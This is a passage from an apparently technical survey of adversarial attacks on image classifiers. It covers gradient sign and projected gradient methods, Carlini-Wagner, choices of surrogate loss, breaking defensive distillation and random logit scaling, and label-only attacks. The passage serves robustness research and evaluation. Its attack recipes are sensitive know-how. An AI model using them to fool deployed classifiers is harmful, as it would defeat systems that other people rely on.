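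The step takes one gradient computation and often works. One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But a single step uses only the gradient at x0, so it can fail even on a linear machine. In the example, suppose the target is class 3 and the ℓ∞ budget is 2.5. At (0, 0) the highest-scoring other class is class 1, and the gap v_3 falls fastest along (1, 1). The step therefore leads to (2.5, 2.5), where the scores are 0, 4.5 and 2 and the classifier outputs class 2. The classifier outputs class 3 at (1, 2), which is also within the budget.

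Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that on some data sets the gradient sign method could not get every input misclassified, even with a very large budget. One can try several budgets and keep the smallest that works, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the result may still be larger than necessary, because the search stays on the line along the sign vector.

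Projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes it for a general norm:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current input and take a step of fixed length in the direction that improves the objective fastest under the chosen norm.
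3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back, which means replacing it by the nearest perturbation of size η or less. For ℓ∞, this clips each entry to the range from −η to η. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length η.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

For images, the attacker also clips the pixel values to their valid range.

In the example with target class 3 and budget 2.5, suppose each step changes both entries by 0.4 and the search starts at (0, 0) instead of a random point. The third step reaches (1.2, 1.2), where class 2 is now the strongest rival. The gap now falls fastest when a decreases and b increases, so the next step goes to (0.8, 1.6). The two steps after that go to (1.2, 2) and then (0.8, 2.4), where the scores are 0, −0.6 and 0.2, so the classifier outputs class 3. The search succeeds because it recomputes the strongest rival at every step.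 A seventh step would raise b to 2.8, and the projection would cut it back to 2.5.

Chan's version of the algorithm measures the budget from the current input instead of the original input, x0, and clips only to the valid pixel range, so ten steps could change a pixel by ten times η. To keep the total change within the budget, the projection must always be defined relative to x0.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) uses the same kind of repeated sign step for targeted attacks, increasing the logarithm of the softmax output for the class with the lowest predicted probability at the start. Targeting a class does not change the projection, so the same program can run both targeted and untargeted attacks.

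Because the search starts from a random point, repeating it can find successful attacks that a single run misses. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) tested a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Extending the search to 100 steps barely lowered the network's accuracy under attack, from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, on a subset of 1,000 images, lowered it to 52.9%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that restarts also help against newer architectures, with three random starts per input raising the success rate on vision transformers and CLIP models.

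### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack is the best-known use of the regularised form. It minimises

‖r‖₂² + λ max(v_t(x0 + r), 0)

where the cut-off gap is the most effective of seven penalties that they compared. The full squared norm doubles the weights in the example, so the attack reaches class 2 from λ = 2/3 up. An untargeted version would use −v_y in place of v_t. The attack runs as follows:

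1. Write each pixel value as x_i = (tanh(u_i) + 1)/2 and search over the new variables u_i. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
2. For a given weight λ, run up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.
3. If the result is in the target class, try a smaller weight, and if it is not, try a larger one. Repeat this binary search for 20 rounds.
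4. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels, repair the result if rounding has undone the attack, and keep the closest success.

The binary search keeps looking for a smaller weight after it finds one that works. In theory, any weight above the threshold would do, but in practice a large weight makes the first steps of gradient descent move quickly towards the target class regardless of distance, and gradient descent then ends at a needlessly large change. When Carlini and Wagner tried weights from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. The smallest successful weight gave a distance within 5% of the best weight's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

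The change of variables replaces two ways of handling pixel limits that Carlini and Wagner considered less suitable. Clipping the pixels after every step interferes with methods such as Adam, which carry information from one step to the next. Clipping them only inside the penalty can leave a pixel stuck far outside its range, where the gradient of the penalty is zero. But tanh never reaches −1 or 1, so a completely black or white pixel would need an infinite u_i, and the program has to stretch the range slightly.

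In their results, the change of variables had little advantage over projection, which clips after every step. With the cut-off gap and random targets on handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for projection and 4.11 for clipping inside the penalty.

The other measures of size need different procedures. The ℓ0 size changes in whole numbers and has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributes least to the goal, and repeat with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. For ℓ∞, a simple penalty works badly because it acts only on the largest entry of r. If the two largest entries are nearly equal, reducing one lets the other grow, and the search alternates between them.

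### What a successful or failed search proves

Once an attacker has found a perturbation, anyone can check it by running the classifier. Its size is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, however poor the search was. A failed search doesn't give a lower bound, because successful inputs may lie where following the gradient does not reach, or the attacker may have used too few steps or the wrong weight.

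An attack can fail even when a network is vulnerable. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image tested against such networks.

The measured robust accuracy of a classifier is therefore also an upper bound. It counts an input as robust whenever the attack fails, but a stronger attack may succeed on some of those inputs. Adding attacks and keeping the best attack result for each input can only tighten the bound.

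### Testing at every budget

A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each test input, and the share of inputs with a distance above η is the robust accuracy at that budget. Plotting this share against η produces a *robustness curve*. In the three-class example, the smallest untargeted ℓ2 distances from (0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) are 0.5, 1 and 2. For these three inputs, the curve starts at 100% and falls to 67%, 33% and 0% at those distances. A maximum-allowable attack gives only one point of the curve per run.

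Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for testing the whole curve with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. The usual alternative, AutoAttack, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks at one budget at a time. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, is based on AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues found that such rankings depend heavily on the budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

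Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles from a pool of seven attack algorithms, with random restarts and runs that steer towards particular wrong classes, although any misclassification counts as success. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A program starts with no queries allocated and repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that improves the results most per extra query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per input. They built the ensembles on 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each classifier and norm.

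They score an attack by the area it removes from under the robustness curve, as a share of the area the full pool removes. The table shows on how many held-out classifiers the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, by this score and by robust accuracy at the standard budget.

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | Standard budget: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
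| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 12 | 13 | 2 of 13 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 of 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 | 10 | 4 of 13 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet classifier at the standard budget, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble, so AutoAttack alone would have overstated the classifier's robustness by almost 5 points. In ℓ∞, which most defences and attacks have focused on, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard budget, by 0.2 points on average. It can also use far fewer queries. On the held-out classifiers, it used about 200 to 7,000 queries per input, depending mainly on how many inputs survived its early attacks.

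The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles over AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets, and they chose the ensembles to maximise the score used in this comparison on the training classifiers. The ensembles' results at the standard budget are more convincing because nobody tuned the ensembles for that test.

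Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save queries. They reject a new classifier if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new classifier's curve. The new classifier would therefore also compare unfavorably under the 12,000-query ensemble, but it could still be the more robust of the two, since the established classifier's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it further.

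All the attacks in the pool are white-box and gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot accurately test a defence that hides its gradients or contains non-differentiable steps. They suggest adding black-box attacks, whose distances could be included in the same minimum for each input.

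## Which function of the discriminants should an attack optimise?

As explained earlier, adding the same function h(x) to every score, or passing every score through the same increasing function φ, leaves decisions and target sets unchanged but can completely change the gradients an attack follows.

In the three-class example, subtracting g_3 from all the scores gives class 3 a score of 0 everywhere. An attacker who tried to reach class 3 by raising its score alone would then find a gradient of (0, 0), although the target set has not moved. The score gap v_3 avoids this problem, because h(x) cancels in the difference between two scores. An increasing function does not cancel. It turns the gap of class t into φ(g_j) − φ(g_t), where j is the strongest rival, and the gradient of the gap into

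φ′(g_j)∇g_j − φ′(g_t)∇g_t

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If φ is almost flat at both scores, hardly any gradient is left.

The softmax combines both operations. It subtracts log(exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K)) from every score and then applies the exponential function, which is almost flat for very negative numbers.

Success provides no gradient to follow, because the predicted class changes only at a decision boundary. Gradient attacks therefore optimise a *surrogate loss*, a function with usable gradients that stands in for success. The choice of loss doesn't change which inputs count as successes, but it can determine whether the search finds one.

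### Cross-entropy and the score gap

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for a class:

CE_c = −log p_c = −g_c + log(exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K))

A targeted attack lowers CE_t, and an untargeted attack raises CE_y. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the softmax outputs. Since these outputs add up to 1, the whole gradient is

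∇CE_c = the sum of p_j(∇g_j − ∇g_c) over all j ≠ c

The gradient of the score gap contains only one of these differences, at full weight:

∇v_c = ∇g_j − ∇g_c, where j is the strongest rival of c

Cross-entropy therefore combines the directions for all the rivals, with weights that add up to 1 − p_c. In an untargeted attack the weights add up to 1 − p_y, which is close to 0 when the classifier is confident in the original class. The table shows the effect at (0, 0) of multiplying all three scores by 10 or 100, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. Classes 2 and 3 tie as strongest rival at this point, and the last column uses class 2.

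| Scores | p_2 and p_3 | ∇CE_1 | ∇v_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −3, −3 | 0.045 | (0.18, 0.045) | (3, 0) |
| 0, −30, −30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | (4 × 10⁻¹², 9 × 10⁻¹³) | (30, 0) |
| 0, −300, −300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | (2 × 10⁻¹²⁸, 5 × 10⁻¹²⁹) | (300, 0) |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient in the last row to exactly zero. A method that uses only the gradient's sign is unaffected by a tiny gradient, but it fails when the gradient is zero because there is no sign to use. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify such zero gradients as one reason why projected gradient descent can overestimate robustness. Rounding can also distort nonzero gradients. Yu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating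 Point*, traces failed attacks to the gradient's relative rounding error, which depends on the difference between the two largest logits.

In a targeted attack the weights add up to 1 − p_t, which starts close to 1, so the exact gradient of CE_t does not vanish. In the last row, ∇CE_2 is about (−300, 0), and an attack that lowers CE_2 would move straight towards class 2. A program can still lose this gradient if it rounds p_2 to zero before taking the logarithm.

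Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which has nothing to do with rounding. With three or more classes, its value does not always show whether the attack has succeeded. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two sets of class probabilities. With ten classes, of which the first is correct, they could be

A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, …, 0.1)
B = (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0)

Only B is misclassified, but the cross-entropy of the correct class is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B. An attacker who maximised this cross-entropy and could reach both would choose A and fail. In general, class y always wins if p_y is above 1/2 and always loses if p_y is below 1/K, but in between it can win or lose.

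The score gap has no such middle range, because its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) confirms.

### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks, each required to be at most 0 exactly when the classifier outputs t. In the table, u_t is the gap computed from softmax outputs instead of logits, and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of max(u, 0). The last two columns give their results on handwritten digits with random targets, where the change of variables described earlier kept pixels in range.

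| Function as printed | Meets the requirement? | Mean ℓ2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = −CE_t + 1 | no, wrong sign | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 = max(u_t, 0) | yes | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 = softplus(u_t) − log 2 | yes | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 = max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | no, too strict | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 = −log(2p_t − 2) | no, undefined | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 = max(v_t, 0) | yes | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 = softplus(v_t) − log 2 | yes | 3.53 | 100% |

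The functions f2 and f6 are 0 when t wins or ties and positive otherwise. The functions f3 and f7 also meet the requirement, because softplus(0) = log 2 and softplus is increasing. The condition in f4, a softmax output of at least 0.5, is sufficient but not necessary, as the earlier example with input (1, 2.1) shows.

As printed, f1 equals 1 + log p_t, which is at most 0 when p_t is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Minimising it would drive the input away from t. Reversing the sign gives CE_t − 1, which falls as p_t rises but still does not meet the requirement. At (1, 2.1), class 3 wins with p_3 ≈ 0.356, but CE_3 − 1 is positive, at about 0.03. At (1.7, 3.3), the scores are 0, 2.1 and 2, so class 2 wins, but CE_3 − 1 is negative, at about −0.19. No other constant would work for three or more classes, because of the middle range described above. The constant does not affect the gradient, so it matters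 only for recognising success.

The formula for f5 is undefined for every input because it takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. Dropping the "− 2" gives −log(2p_t), which is at most 0 exactly when p_t is at least 0.5, the same condition as in f4. This repaired function differs from CE_t only by a constant, so it would have the same gradient as the repaired f1. However, f1 and f5 gave clearly different distances in the experiment, which suggests that the program did not use the repaired formula for at least one of them.

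The distances in the table cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for the probability gap f2 leaves out the 56% of cases in which the search failed and doesn't show that f2 gives a better attack. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the pixels after every step instead of changing variables, f2 succeeded in 74% of cases, but the mean distance was 15.06. The logit gap f6 always succeeded, and it had the smallest mean distance in the table of the functions that did. Its smooth version f7 came close. Since f2 and f6 describe exactly the same target set, the difference between 44% success for f2 and 100% for f6 comes entirely from how well the search can use each function.

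### Why the probabilities mislead the search

Carlini and Wagner explain the poor results of f1 and f4 through the penalty weight λ, which must balance the loss against the distance throughout the search. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the straight path from an image to a successfully altered version of it, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images. The softmax output therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the boundary.

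Suppose there are two classes and the logit gap falls steadily from 14 to 0. The slope of p_t with respect to the gap has size p_t(1 − p_t), which is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at the start and 0.25 at the tie, about 300,000 times larger. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the search should keep the change small. In their tests, f4 needed an average weight of about a million. The slope of the logit gap is constant, so one weight works for the whole path.

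This account fits f4, and the same flatness affects f2 and f3, but it fits f1 less well. The gradient of −log p_t is the gradient of −p_t divided by p_t, and the division cancels the factor that makes f4 flat. Carlini and Wagner report that the gradient of f1 was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest successful adversarial image. Those figures would be consistent with the cross-entropy of the original class, whose gradient shrinks with 1 − p_y, but raising that loss does not push the image towards any particular target class. The logit gap clearly performed better than f1 in the experiments, but the reason is less clear.

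### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation shows how far a saturated softmax can mislead an evaluation. This defense trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed that, during training, the logits of both networks be divided by a constant T, the *temperature*, before the softmax, and that T be set to 1 when the second network is used.

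The test attack made large changes to a few input values, at most 112 per image. Its success rate on handwritten digits fell from 95% to 0.5% at T = 100, but was still 24.67% at T = 5 (over 900 attempts, nine targets for each of 100 images). On CIFAR-10 its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The paper attributes the improvement to the network being less sensitive to its input, and cites small gradients as evidence. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. But gradients that small are near the lower limit of the 32-bit format that the experiments used, and multiplying all the logits by a large constant would also produce them without moving any decision boundary.

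Carlini and Wagner found that this is largely what had happened. Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger, and they keep that size when the division stops. The sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. The softmax outputs for the wrong classes were so small that most rounded to zero, along with their gradients. Either dividing the logits by T again or replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap made the older penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues work.

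Two older attacks failed for other reasons. A version of the few-pixel attack that used logits added up the rivals' scores with equal weight instead of taking their maximum, so it could reject a helpful change because it also raised the score of a class with no chance of winning. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Their own attacks on the logit gap never failed against distilled networks, and the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance on handwritten digits. They conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness, although the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

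They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary network, requiring the target class to lead by a margin κ, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the distilled network. Nearly all of them worked with κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough for attacks to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### A loss without a scale

The logit gap does not saturate, but it still depends on the scale of the scores, and an extreme scale could in principle cause rounding problems here too. Croce and Hein remove this dependence by dividing the gap by another difference between scores. Their *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) loss is

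DLR = v_y / (g_(1) − g_(3))

where g_(1) and g_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores at the input. An untargeted attack maximises it. Adding the same number to all the scores changes neither difference, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant multiplies both equally.

The denominator uses the third-highest score because using the second-highest would make the gradient zero while y has the highest score. In that region, g_(1) − g_(2) equals −v_y, so the ratio would always be −1. With the third-highest score, the loss lies between −1 and 0 until the attack reaches the boundary. In the example, it rises from −1 at (0, 0) to −0.6 at (0.5, 0) and 0 at (1, 0), and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change these values. The loss requires at least three classes, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* sets it to 0 when the top three scores tie.

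Croce and Hein point out that the denominator also makes the loss higher at inputs where the second class is close to the first and the third is far behind. An attack can therefore increase the loss without getting closer to a boundary. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (0, −1) lowers only g_3, from −3 to −4. This raises the loss from −1 to −0.75, although class 1 still leads by 3.

Croce and Hein say that the DLR loss has the same degrees of freedom as the classifier's decision. This claim is too strong, because applying the same nonlinear increasing function to all the scores can change DLR but never changes the decision. DLR does not change when the scores are multiplied by a positive factor that varies from input to input, because the factor cancels at each input. Such a factor does affect an attack on the plain gap between scores, because its variation contributes to the gap's gradient.

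For a chosen class t, the numerator becomes g_t − g_y and the denominator becomes g_(1) − (g_(3) + g_(4))/2. Averaging the third and fourth scores prevents the loss from being constant when t is in third place. Because the numerator compares t only with y, a positive value shows that the classifier does not predict y, but not that it predicts t.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses in Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of projected gradient descent, which adjusts its step size automatically. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit gap and 48.53% with DLR, so DLR gave the strongest attack on average. The differences were much larger for some classifiers. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under cross-entropy and 44.50% under untargeted DLR, and another had 89.48% and 0.49%. Dividing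 the first classifier's logits by a constant was alone enough to make the cross-entropy attack far more effective. The losses differed little for ℓ2 attacks.

### What current attack suites use

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, uses both kinds of loss. It runs APGD on untargeted cross-entropy, APGD on the targeted DLR loss for nine target classes, a minimum-norm attack that linearises the decision boundaries, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the scores. Among 49 defended classifiers, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

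Cross-entropy is still useful against defences that add randomness to the network. Under these defences, an input that barely crosses the boundary on one run may not cross it on the next. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the original class after the input has crossed, which makes misclassification more reliable. On all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR.

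Cross-entropy can also be the better loss at the start of an attack. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) use it in the initialisation phase of APGD and switch to DLR for the rest of the search. The table gives the robust accuracy of two defended classifiers, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
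|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 37.43% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 32.52% |
| cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 31.44% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 36.45% |
| targeted DLR | 67.29% | 31.28% |

The combination nearly matched the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 (276 seconds versus 1,938). A plausible reason is that cross-entropy uses all the rival classes at the start, while the DLR numerator uses only the one currently in second place.

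The logit gap or DLR is the better single choice for a white-box attack. A thorough evaluation also runs a cross-entropy attack and at least one attack that needs no gradients.

### When the attacker sees only scores

A score-based attacker can still optimise these losses. Some attacks estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the loss changes, while others, such as Square Attack, try a random change and keep it if the loss improves.

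If the system returns softmax outputs, the attacker should take their logarithms before comparing classes, for the same reason that f6 worked better than f2. This recovers the logit gap unless the system rounds its outputs too coarsely. For example, if the logits are 0, −30 and −30 and the system rounds its outputs to six decimal places, the attacker receives 1, 0 and 0 and cannot recover the gap.

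### When the attacker sees only labels

HopSkipJump, the decision-based attack of Chen and colleagues, uses only the sign of the gap, as explained earlier. Its authors use "discriminant function" for the function that returns the whole list of class probabilities. The attack starts from an input that already succeeds, such as the original image blended with enough noise, and repeats three steps:

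1. Search along the path towards x0 for the boundary, halving the interval each time.
2. Move from the boundary point by a tiny distance in many random directions. Add up the directions that succeed, subtract those that fail, and divide by their number.
3. Take a step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the new input succeeds.

Suppose an untargeted attack in the example has reached the boundary point (1, 0) and tries the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The first two lead into class 2 and the last two into class 1. The result of Step 2 is (0.75, −0.15), which is close to the true direction of ∇v_1, (1, 0). Chen and colleagues prove that the expected result approaches the true direction as the test distance shrinks, if the point is on the boundary and the gap is smooth there.

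The attack uses only the classifier's decisions, so changing the scores without changing the decisions does not affect it. On a distilled network for handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on 11% with the same budget and 50,000 queries. A repeated white-box gradient sign attack succeeded on 7.4% on that network, so the network's resistance did not come from hidden gradients.

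These attacks need many queries to find small perturbations. For untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, the median ℓ2 distance fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues note that a system could hinder such attacks by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low.

### Random logit scaling

A defender who must return scores can change the gradients without changing the decisions. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits for each query by a new random number m, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This raises the ratio of any two softmax outputs, p_i/p_j, to the power m. Since m is positive, the order of the classes and the accuracy stay the same.

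A gradient estimate can be badly wrong if m changes between queries. Moving from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) raises v_1 from −3 to −2.97, a slope of 3. If m is 2 for the first query and 1 for the second, the attacker sees −6 and −2.97 and computes a slope of 303. If m is 1 and then 2, the computed slope is −294, which has the wrong sign. In a random search, one small m can make a useless change look like a great improvement, and it is then harder for later changes to beat that misleadingly high value.

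With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on every test image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Scaling reduced the success rate to 59.85% with the narrow range and 43.05% with the wide one. Three other defences, which add noise to the input, the internal features or the logits, left the success rate between 66% and 90%, and all three reduced the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, scaling with the wide range reduced the success rate from 100% to 48.52%. Scaling protects less against larger changes, and with a budget of 0.1, Square Attack still succeeded on 85.48% of the CIFAR-10 images when the wide range was used.

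The defence makes confidence figures less reliable. The expected calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.027 to about 0.040 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends each input k times and averages the answers. With the narrow range, Square Attack succeeded on 40% of images for k = 1, 55% for k = 10 and 74% for k = 100. They argue that a wider range forces the attacker to average more queries, but the effect is small for averaged logits. The number of queries needed then depends on the spread of m relative to its mean, which is 52% for the narrow range and 58% for the wide one. Accordingly, the attack succeeded on 70% to 74% of images at k = 50 and k = 100 with either range.

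A scale-free loss such as DLR would be a more direct test than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, and the factor m cancels in DLR. The attacker would compute −1 at (0, 0) and about −0.993 at (0.01, 0) whatever the two values of m were, and could estimate the slope from these two queries. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that scaling also protects against surrogate losses in general, but their argument does not cover a loss that does not depend on scale. Returning rounded softmax outputs instead of logits would make the ratio harder to compute, especially when a large m pushes the outputs to 0 and 1.

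A similar defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, alters the scores without randomness so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves, which traps the search in false minima. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by reversing the search direction after every ten failed steps, which raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

They acknowledge that random scaling offers no guarantee against an attacker with enough queries, and that it has little effect on decision-based attacks. HopSkipJump would receive the same labels with or without the scaling. The defence can therefore force an attacker to switch from scores to labels, which usually means thousands of queries per image instead of dozens, but it doesn't change which inputs succeed.

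## Should an untargeted attack aim at particular classes?

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so its natural objective is to raise the score gap v_y, which compares the original class with its strongest rival at the current input. Because the smallest untargeted perturbation always leads to some particular class, an attacker can also look for it by aiming at one class at a time. The chosen class only guides the search, as in the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, so a run aimed at class 3 that ends in class 2 still counts as a success.

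An aimed run of this kind is simpler than a real targeted attack, which must raise g_t to at least the score of every other class. The aimed run only has to raise g_t − g_y above 0, because class y then no longer has the highest score, even if a class other than t does.

### Climbing towards the wrong class

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a linear classifier with a one-dimensional input to show why aiming can help. A case like theirs has a single number a as input, x0 = 0, a budget of 1 and the scores

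g_1 = 0
g_2 = 0.5a − 1
g_3 = −1.5a − 1

The classifier outputs class 1 at x0. The attack cannot produce class 2, because that class's score is at most −0.5 within the budget. Class 3 scores higher than class 1 when a is below −2/3.

The score gap v_1 is the larger of g_2 and g_3. It equals g_2 when a is positive and g_3 when a is negative, and g_2 rises to the right while g_3 rises to the left. A gradient search that starts at a positive a therefore climbs to a = 1, where class 1 still leads by 0.5, while one that starts at a negative a climbs to −1 and succeeds. With random starts, one run succeeds half of the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. If one run instead raises g_2 − g_1 and the other raises g_3 − g_1, the attack always succeeds, because the second run moves left from any starting point.

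In a more extreme version by Gowal and colleagues, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time. Each start therefore has about a 13% chance of success, and an attacker would need 21 starts for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

Cross-entropy can fail in the same way. It takes both rivals into account, and in the example class 3's score changes three times as fast as class 2's, so the attack moves right only from starting points above about 0.55. A single run succeeds about 77% of the time.

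### MultiTargeted and its guarantee

Gowal and colleagues call their attack MultiTargeted. It works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class t.
2. Start from a random input within the budget and take projected gradient steps that raise g_t − g_y.
3. Stop if the classifier no longer outputs y. Otherwise, go on to the next wrong class, and after the last one begin again with new random starts.

Their theorem covers classifiers whose scores are linear throughout the set of allowed inputs, provided that this set is convex. In that case K − 1 runs, one for each wrong class, find the allowed input with the highest v_y, so they find a successful input whenever there is one. Budgets in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ give convex sets, with or without limits on pixel values, but a budget in ℓ0 does not. The proof has two steps:

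1. For a fixed t, the difference g_t − g_y is linear. If some allowed input z has a higher difference than the current input, the straight path to z stays inside the set and the difference rises steadily along it. The search therefore cannot get stuck at a false peak, wherever it starts.
2. At every input, v_y is the largest of the K − 1 differences. Its highest value in the set is therefore the largest of their K − 1 separate maxima, and keeping the best run finds it.

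Step 1 fails for v_y itself because v_y is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. A convex function is easy to minimise but can have several peaks, like the two ends of the V in the example.

An exactly linear classifier needs no search, because the formulas for linear machines give the answer directly. The theorem is relevant to neural networks that are almost linear within a small budget. It is not enough for the score lists that the attacker can produce to form a convex set, although Gowal and colleagues suggest that it is. Suppose there are two classes, with g_1 = 0 and g_2 = 2a² + a − 2 for a between −1 and 1. The score lists form a line segment, which is convex, but a run that starts below −0.25 climbs to a = −1, where class 2 trails by 1, and misses the successful attack at a = 1.

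If the set of allowed inputs is not convex, either method can be better, even on a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the ordinary search succeeds from more starting points than MultiTargeted. When the input is shifted slightly, MultiTargeted succeeds from more.

To see how often the trap occurs, they ran a million trials, each with a random linear classifier that had a one-dimensional input and weights and constants drawn between −1 and 1. With three classes and two random starts, the ordinary search succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where success was possible, while MultiTargeted always succeeds in such cases. The ordinary search's success rate was 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. It never failed when both were, because if both lie on the same side of x0, both differences rise towards that side, and if they lie on opposite sides,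 the search succeeds at either end.

With more classes, the ordinary search also became less reliable as the number of reachable classes fell. A robust classifier has few reachable wrong classes, so the ordinary search is most likely to overestimate robustness on the classifiers that are hardest to attack.

### Results on neural networks

Gowal and colleagues then compared the two attacks on networks trained to resist attacks, giving both the same number of gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary search had 180 random starts per image and MultiTargeted had 20 for each of the nine wrong classes, with 1,000 steps per start. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both had ten times as many starts. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

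| Classifier | Ordinary search | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained by Madry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a method called TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, trained by Madry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

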